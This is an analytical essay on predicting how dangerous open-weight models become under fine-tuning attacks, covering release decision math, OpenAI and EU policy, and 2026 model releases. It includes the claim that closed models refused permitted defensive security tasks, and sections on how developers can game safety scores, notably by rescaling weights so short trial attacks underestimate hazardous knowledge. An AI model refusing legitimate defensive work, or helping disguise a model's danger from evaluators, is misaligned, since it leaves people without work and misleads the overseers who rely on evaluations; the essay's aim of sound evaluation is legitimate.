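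*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned 13 models on insecure code and measured how much this made them misbehave on unrelated subjects. This misbehavior had a correlation of 0.67 with model size, but only two models showed it consistently. The paper notes that the two largest models, or differences between families, could account for the whole correlation. To separate the effect of size from that of family, a study needs several sizes from each of several families. Testing three models for each combination of three sizes and three families would take 27 full attacks.

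### When developers train for a good score

Once a score influences which models a company can release, developers have a reason to improve the score itself. In Song and colleagues' experiment with J-Access, training against the score made the models look better while an attack recovered more.

This can happen without anyone intending to cheat. Suppose a developer has 20 candidate versions of a model, and a full attack would bring each of them to 50 on a test of dangerous skills. If the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of five points, the lowest of the 20 predicted scores will be about 41 on average. A developer who releases the version with the lowest predicted score will underestimate its danger by about nine points, even if the predictor is right on average. This error grows as the developer compares more versions.

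Short trial attacks can mislead in the same way if developers train models to resist them. Che and colleagues trained TAR models against simulated 16-step attacks, then tried nine fine-tuning attacks, five of which lasted 16 steps or fewer. Only one of the nine raised a TAR model's accuracy by more than ten points, so the short attacks made TAR look like the safest method. But TAR had also cut the model's score on a conversation test from 0.78 to 0.12, and other researchers had already overcome it with longer attacks.

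A developer can even change how fast a model learns without changing its outputs. For example, if a model multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, only their product affects the output. The product is 1 if both weights are 1, and also if a is 10 and b is 0.1, so these two models give identical outputs. But the first step of gradient descent changes the product in proportion to a² + b², which is 2 for the first model and about 100 for the second, so the second starts learning about 50 times faster.

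In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) similarly rescaled some of the weights in a filtered and an unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* so that the changes cancelled out and the models' outputs stayed the same. They then fine-tuned each model three times, with different random seeds, for 293 steps on WMDP's biology questions.

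| Model | Steps to reach 60% on the training questions (median) | Final accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 150 | 45.3% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 225 | 42.7% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn fast | 125 | 54.0% |

After rescaling, the unfiltered model looked safer than the filtered one, although it retained everything it had learned from the hazardous texts. A developer could therefore rescale a model to get a good result on a short trial attack without making it safer, since an attacker could reverse the rescaling. Scores based on curvature have the same weakness, because rescaling also changes the curvature.

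Rosati and colleagues' experiment shows that a short attack with one training algorithm can rank two models in the wrong order. Their results don't establish their broader conclusion that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is simply an artifact of how the weights were scaled. The faster version of the filtered model still scored six points below the unfiltered model on new questions, though with three runs each this difference could be chance. The experiment also used plain gradient descent, while many attackers use algorithms such as AdamW, on which rescaling has a different effect.

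Evaluators can make a score harder to exploit by keeping part of the test secret, as the UK AI Security Institute did with its attack. They can also vary the training algorithm and step size in trial attacks, so that a change that slows one attack doesn't slow them all. Neither precaution corrects the bias from choosing the best-scoring of many versions. To correct it, someone has to attack the version the developer chose.

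### Testing again with each generation

A predictor can become less accurate as models improve, even if nobody trains against it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) presents a model of how this happens to ordinary tests. A question separates models best when its difficulty is close to their ability. It becomes less useful as more models answer it correctly, or if developers train on similar questions. A predictor that relies on a fixed set of questions would then give every new model nearly the same score, even if an attacker could make some of them far more dangerous than others.

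Researchers should therefore attack some models from each new generation and check the predictions for those models separately before adding the results to the old data. Combining them first could hide a change in accuracy. If a predictor's average error was 3 points on 60 older models and 20 points on five new ones, the combined average would be only 4.3 points.

A few attacks are enough to reveal a large shift, but not to rule out a rare failure. If the predictor is as likely to be too high as too low, the chance that all five new results exceed their predictions is 1 in 32, or about 3%. A team that saw this would have good reason to stop relying on the predictor for that generation of models until it had attacked more of them.

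## How much error a release decision can bear

Every predictor makes some errors, so a developer has to decide how many it can accept. That depends on how serious the consequences of each kind of error are and how much it would cost to run a full attack instead.

### What the two errors cost

The harm from a missed danger is whatever harm people do with the model that they couldn't have done without it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for testing its models before release, covers harm that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new laws in California and Europe, sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident.

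A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can limit harm from misuse by shutting the service down. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* rates misuse of hosted models as a fairly small worry because small-scale misuse will probably come to light before large-scale misuse, and the company can then withdraw the model. Early signs of misuse are much less useful to a developer that has released the weights, because it can't take back the copies.

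Closing a service helps less if the harm comes all at once, because closing it after one devastating attack would prevent only later attacks. OpenAI gives a risk its closest attention only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

A developer can also use a fine-tuning service as a trial before an open release. Casper and colleagues point out that such a developer would usually leave customers' data unrestricted so that it could watch realistic misuse. But an attacker who expects the weights to be released could wait for them, so a trial without incidents is weak evidence of safety.

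A false alarm deprives people of a useful model. The release of DeepSeek R1, for example, let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier, according to Casper and colleagues. Developers can correct this error by testing further and releasing the model later. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, notes that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests. OpenAI released the model in August. A false alarm may therefore only delay a release, unless the developer never looks at the model again.

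### Release or withhold

Suppose the developer can only release the model or withhold it. Let p be the chance that an attacker within the budget could make the model dangerous, given its score and everything else the developer knows. Let L be the expected loss from releasing a dangerous model, and c the benefit lost by withholding a safe one.

Releasing the model has an expected cost of pL, and withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − p)c. Release is the better choice when

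pL < (1 − p)c, so p < c/(c + L).

If L is $1 billion and c is $50 million, the developer should release only if the chance of danger is below 4.8%. If the developer instead offered a fine-tuning service that it could close before 95% of the harm happened, L would fall to $50 million and the limit would rise to 50%.

The chance p differs from the predictor's miss rate, which is the share of dangerous models that it classifies as safe. If a predictor misses half of all dangerous models and one model in 1,000 is dangerous, a model classified as safe has only about a 0.05% chance of being dangerous. If one in five is dangerous, the chance is more than 10%. A developer therefore needs some idea of how common dangerous models are before it can use a miss rate to decide whether to release a model.

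### When a full attack is worth its price

The developer can also run the full attack at price k, withhold the model if the attack succeeds and release it otherwise. Let s be the chance that the attack finds the danger if there is one. The expected cost is then k + p(1 − s)L, which is the price of the attack plus the loss from dangers that it fails to find. This is less than the cost of releasing the model without an attack when

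k + p(1 − s)L < pL, so p > k/(sL).

If the attack costs $2 million and finds 80% of dangers, and L is still $1 billion, the attack is worth its cost when the chance of danger is above 0.25%. A developer with only the first two choices could release when that chance was as high as 4.8%, so the option of an attack makes the standard for untested release about 19 times stricter.

If danger is likely enough, withholding the model at once costs less than attacking it. The attack is the better of those two choices as long as

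p < (c − k)/(c + (1 − s)L),

which is 19% with the same figures. The developer should release the model untested below 0.25%, attack it between 0.25% and 19%, and withhold it above that.

To justify skipping the attack, the developer needs evidence that fewer than 0.25% of the models that the predictor calls safe are dangerous. By the rule of three, that takes full attacks on about 1,200 such models, with none found dangerous. At $2 million each, the attacks would cost $2.4 billion, so the predictor would have to replace another 1,200 attacks before it saved any money. If the attacks find only 80% of dangerous models, some of the predictor's misses would go unnoticed, and the developer would need to test about 1,500 models instead.

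The requirement changes a great deal with the price of the attack and the size of the loss. The table keeps s at 0.8.

| Price of the attack | Loss from a dangerous release | Attack pays above | Confirmed-safe predictions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $100 million | 2.5% | 120 |
| $2 million | $1 billion | 0.25% | 1,200 |
| $2 million | $100 billion | 0.0025% | 120,000 |
| $4,000 | $1 billion | 0.0005% | 600,000 |

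The last row uses the approximate price of a 40-run sweep on a small model. At that price, an attack is almost always worth running, even if it finds far fewer than 80% of dangers. Developers therefore have the least need for a predictor where attacks are cheap, which is also where researchers can most easily validate one.

### What the calculation leaves out

The rules treat a model as either dangerous or not, and the loss from releasing a dangerous one as a single figure, L. L is an average that includes the chance that nobody misuses the model. For example, a dangerous model with a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, and no other harm, has an L of $1 billion.

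The value of s is unknown because nobody knows how far an attack falls short of the worst case. It may also be lower for the models that the predictor misses. For example, if a model becomes dangerous only with unusually good training data, both the score and the test attack may fail to reveal it. If s were 0.2 for such models, the attack would be worth running only above 1%. This limit is higher because the attack would miss 80% of dangers, so it is not reassuring.

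The calculation also covers only one release. If developers release 100 models, each with an independent 0.25% chance of being dangerous, there is a 22% chance that at least one is dangerous.

The acceptable chance of danger also depends on whose losses count. A developer receives much of the benefit of a release, while strangers would suffer most of the harm. A developer that counts only a tenth of the loss would skip testing with real fine-tuning attacks at up to a 2.5% chance of danger, which is ten times the limit for society.

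A deeper objection is that nobody can assign a monetary value to a catastrophe. Thousands of deaths have no market price, and many people would reject any sum offered in exchange for them. Treating the loss as infinite doesn't help, because both limits then fall to zero and the developer could never release anything, however small the risk.

One reply is to work backwards from a decision to the dollar loss it implies, whether or not the loss has a true price. A developer that releases a model with a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, and declines to pay $2 million for an attack that would find 80% of dangers, is acting as if the loss were below $500 million. If it isn't willing to defend that figure in public, it should run the attack.

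Another reply is to set a maximum chance of danger directly, on moral or political grounds, and use prices only to find the least expensive way of staying below it. This avoids weighing lives against a developer's revenue, but it doesn't make the evidence easier to get. For a maximum of one in 100,000, about 300,000 predictions of "safe" would have to be checked without finding a miss, so no practical validation study could show that a predictor met it.

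### Three uses for an imperfect score

A developer might use a predictor to replace full attacks, to choose which models to attack, or to watch for changes between versions of one model. The developer can accept much more error in some of these uses than in others.

The case for replacing the attack is strongest for developers who can't afford one. They can only release or withhold, so in the example their error limit is 4.8%, and about 60 "safe" predictions, all confirmed by attacks, would be enough. But no published study has attacked 60 independent models with a budget close to the one OpenAI used to attack gpt-oss. The case is much weaker for a developer that can afford the attack, because the stricter limit of 0.25% applies. Replacing attacks also removes the main way of discovering that the predictor has stopped working, so the first sign of a missed danger might be actual misuse.

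Using the score to choose which models to attack requires much less accuracy. Suppose a developer has 20 candidate models, one of which is dangerous, and enough money to attack five. Suppose also that an attack on the dangerous model has an 80% chance of revealing the danger. If the developer picks five models at random, it has a 20% chance of finding the dangerous one. If it instead attacks the five models with the highest scores, and the predictor ranks the dangerous model in the top five 70% of the time, the chance rises to 56%. For this use, the predictor only has to do better than random choice and simple rules such as choosing the largest models.

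The developer still has to decide what to do with the other 15 models. There is a 30% chance that the dangerous one is among them, and releasing them untested would mean relying on the score instead of an attack. Releasing only models that it has attacked would be safer. A developer that always attacks the highest-scoring models also learns nothing about dangerous models that the predictor scores low. It could use one of the five attacks on a model drawn at random from the rest, which would slightly lower its chance of finding the dangerous model now but provide evidence about the predictor's errors over time.

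To watch for change, a developer runs a full attack on one version of a model, scores every later version, and attacks again if the score rises by more than a set amount. The advantage is that errors common to both versions cancel out. If the errors of the two scores each have a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of r with each other, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of

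σ√(2(1 − r)).

If each score's error has a standard deviation σ of 5 points and the two errors have a correlation r of 0.9, the error in the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, less than half that of a single score. If the errors are unrelated, it is 7.1 points, more than that of either score alone. A small update to a model probably leaves most of the error common to the old and new scores, but a new training method may not.

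This use would fit a gap in OpenAI's policy. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model that OpenAI fine-tunes or distills from an earlier one below the danger threshold ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capabilities have risen significantly. A predictor could provide that reason. The developer should compare each version with the last one it attacked, rather than with the previous version. Otherwise, if the alarm is set at five points and each update adds three, four updates would add 12 points without triggering it. A score will also miss changes that its sample doesn't cover, such as new skill in another field.

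### What OpenAI and the law require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says that tests should approximate what an adversary could get out of a model, for example by including fine-tuning if OpenAI will release the weights. Releasing an existing model's weights or opening it to fine-tuning can also trigger a new assessment. OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people may later achieve with it.

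OpenAI also combines cheap tests with expensive ones. It introduced "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests with preset warning levels, to keep up with more frequent releases. "Deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts, check whether the automated results are right. If a model stays below the warning levels, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model is below the threshold and recommend no further action. The cheap tests then replace the expensive ones, although for an open-weight model OpenAI may have run the cheap tests on a version it had already fine-tuned.

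OpenAI's policy requires evaluations with "high precision and high recall". Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of dangerous models that the evaluation catches, so OpenAI recognises both kinds of error. But it doesn't say how high either figure must be. AI Lab Watch also found the policy's thresholds unclear. For example, the biology and chemistry threshold doesn't specify whether a model must be able to help 0.01% of novices or all of them. METR similarly complained that the thresholds for gpt-oss were undisclosed. Without a defined threshold and a tolerable error rate, nobody outside the company can tell whether a predictor is accurate enough for its decisions.

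OpenAI can still deploy a hosted model that reaches its "High" level if it has adequate safeguards, such as refusals that withstand attack, monitoring of users and access limited to trusted people. None of these would hold once people had downloaded the weights. A "High" rating would therefore probably rule out an open-weight release, so an error of a few points near the threshold could decide whether the weights are released.

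In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that it would revise this policy and needed a broader approach. It was still applying the policy a few weeks later, in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the top level, "Critical", for cybersecurity.

The code of practice for general-purpose AI that accompanies the EU's AI Act has developers describe how they assess and reduce large-scale risks. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both this code and California's law on frontier AI, OpenAI says that it accepts a remaining risk only after allowing "appropriate safety margins". It doesn't give a number for these margins, but it gives the example that it has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had crossed it, even without direct evidence.

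This standard is hard for a predictor to meet. Even if a predictor were right about all 30 models in a test, the rule of three says only that its error rate is below about 10%, with 95% confidence. A company could meet the standard by adding a margin to the predicted result, but the margin would have to cover both the predictor's error and the amount by which the test attacks fall short of what a real attacker could achieve.

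Following the European code may not make a release safe enough. METR (2025) based its template for company safety policies mainly on the code's safety and security chapter, but said it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels.

Federal rules in the United States are looser. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has drafted voluntary guidance on managing misuse risk, and the White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the framework did not then cover open models, whose release developers can't reverse.

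### What developers reported in 2026

Amazon (2026) announced Ergo, a large open-weight release, on 1 December with results on coding, science and office work. It promoted open weights as a way for customers to adapt the model with their own data. The headline results measure how well the model works as released, and none comes from a fine-tuning attack.

The French developer Mistral took more steps with Mistral Large 4, opening a public preview on 6 October and holding back the weights until later that month. In the meantime, it gave cybersecurity experts, vetted partners and state authorities a version to test with reduced moderation and expanded cyber abilities. That version is closer to what an attacker would have than the public one, and the testing gave Mistral a chance to change its plans before the release became permanent.

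When Mistral released the weights, it highlighted a 96.6% refusal rate on malicious cyber requests, the highest it had measured among open models. This figure, too, describes only the model as released. Mistral also continued reinforcement training for three weeks after the preview, and the model's score on one test of command-line work rose from 28% to 41%. A safety test of the preview might therefore have underestimated the released model, and a score that tracks changes between versions could have shown whether to repeat the test.

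Amazon and Mistral may have run fine-tuning attacks that they didn't feature in these announcements. These would have been expensive, because Ergo has 598 billion parameters, according to Amazon's download page, and Mistral Large 4 has about a trillion. Most published tests of predictors used models with fewer than 15 billion. OpenAI, with gpt-oss, and Thinking Machines, with Inkling, remain the clearest examples of developers that reported running such attacks.

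At the other extreme, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. According to The Next Web, Z.ai published no safety framework for the model, although it co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues that recommends testing what well-resourced attackers could extract. An attacker has no refusals to remove from a model like this, so a predictor needs to estimate only the capability gain from fine-tuning.

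Mistral argues that strict controls also do harm. On a test that requires reproducing a real software flaw and then repairing it, as people defending computer systems need to do, Mistral Large 4 scored 82%, while two leading closed models scored close to zero because they refused the task. The Next Web also reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replies that such arguments are overstated, because attackers can change tactics in a week and an organisation such as a hospital cannot. They disagree partly about the size of c and L, and a more accurate predictor wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

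### Absolute or marginal risk

A release decision can use an absolute standard, which compares the attacked model with a fixed danger line, or a marginal standard, which measures how much the release would add to what people can already do with other models. Wallace and colleagues used both for gpt-oss. They compared the attacked model with o3 for the absolute standard, and found by the marginal standard that it added little to the biological capabilities of existing open-weight models.

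The decision rules support the marginal standard, because L should count only harm that would not have happened anyway. If an attacker can already download an equally dangerous model, withholding another one prevents little harm. Suppose this reduces L from $1 billion to $50 million. Running the full attack is then worth its cost only when the chance of danger is above 5%, instead of 0.25%, and the developer needs 60 confirmed-safe predictions instead of 1,200.

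The developer should have good evidence for this comparison because so much depends on it, but even OpenAI couldn't attack existing models as thoroughly as its own. A predictor could score all of them with little compute, but its errors probably differ between developers' models, so the estimated difference between two models could be less accurate than either score. Closed models are also a poor baseline for an open release because their owners can still withdraw them.

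Petropoulos and colleagues call the comparison with existing models a "moving target" and object that developers apply it without outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. If one developer releases a dangerous model, this comparison gives every other developer a reason to match it.

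Small steps can have the same effect. Suppose the danger line is 60 and the most dangerous open model reaches 58 after an attack. Five developers then release models one after another, each three points above the last, and each developer argues that the increase is small. The fifth model reaches 73. An absolute standard would have blocked the first release, which reached 61.

An absolute standard also has a weakness. Once a model that reaches 73 is freely available, withholding one that reaches 62 deprives users of it and prevents very little harm. OpenAI's policy therefore allows it to lower its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.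 The last condition would be hard to meet with open weights, because attackers could remove the safeguards from both models.

A fixed baseline avoids the gradual rise while still measuring what a model adds. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry already uses one. It compares the help a model gives novices with the tools available in 2021, so later releases by other companies don't change the comparison. Researchers can also check a predictor's old and new scores against the same baseline, even after the most dangerous available model has changed.
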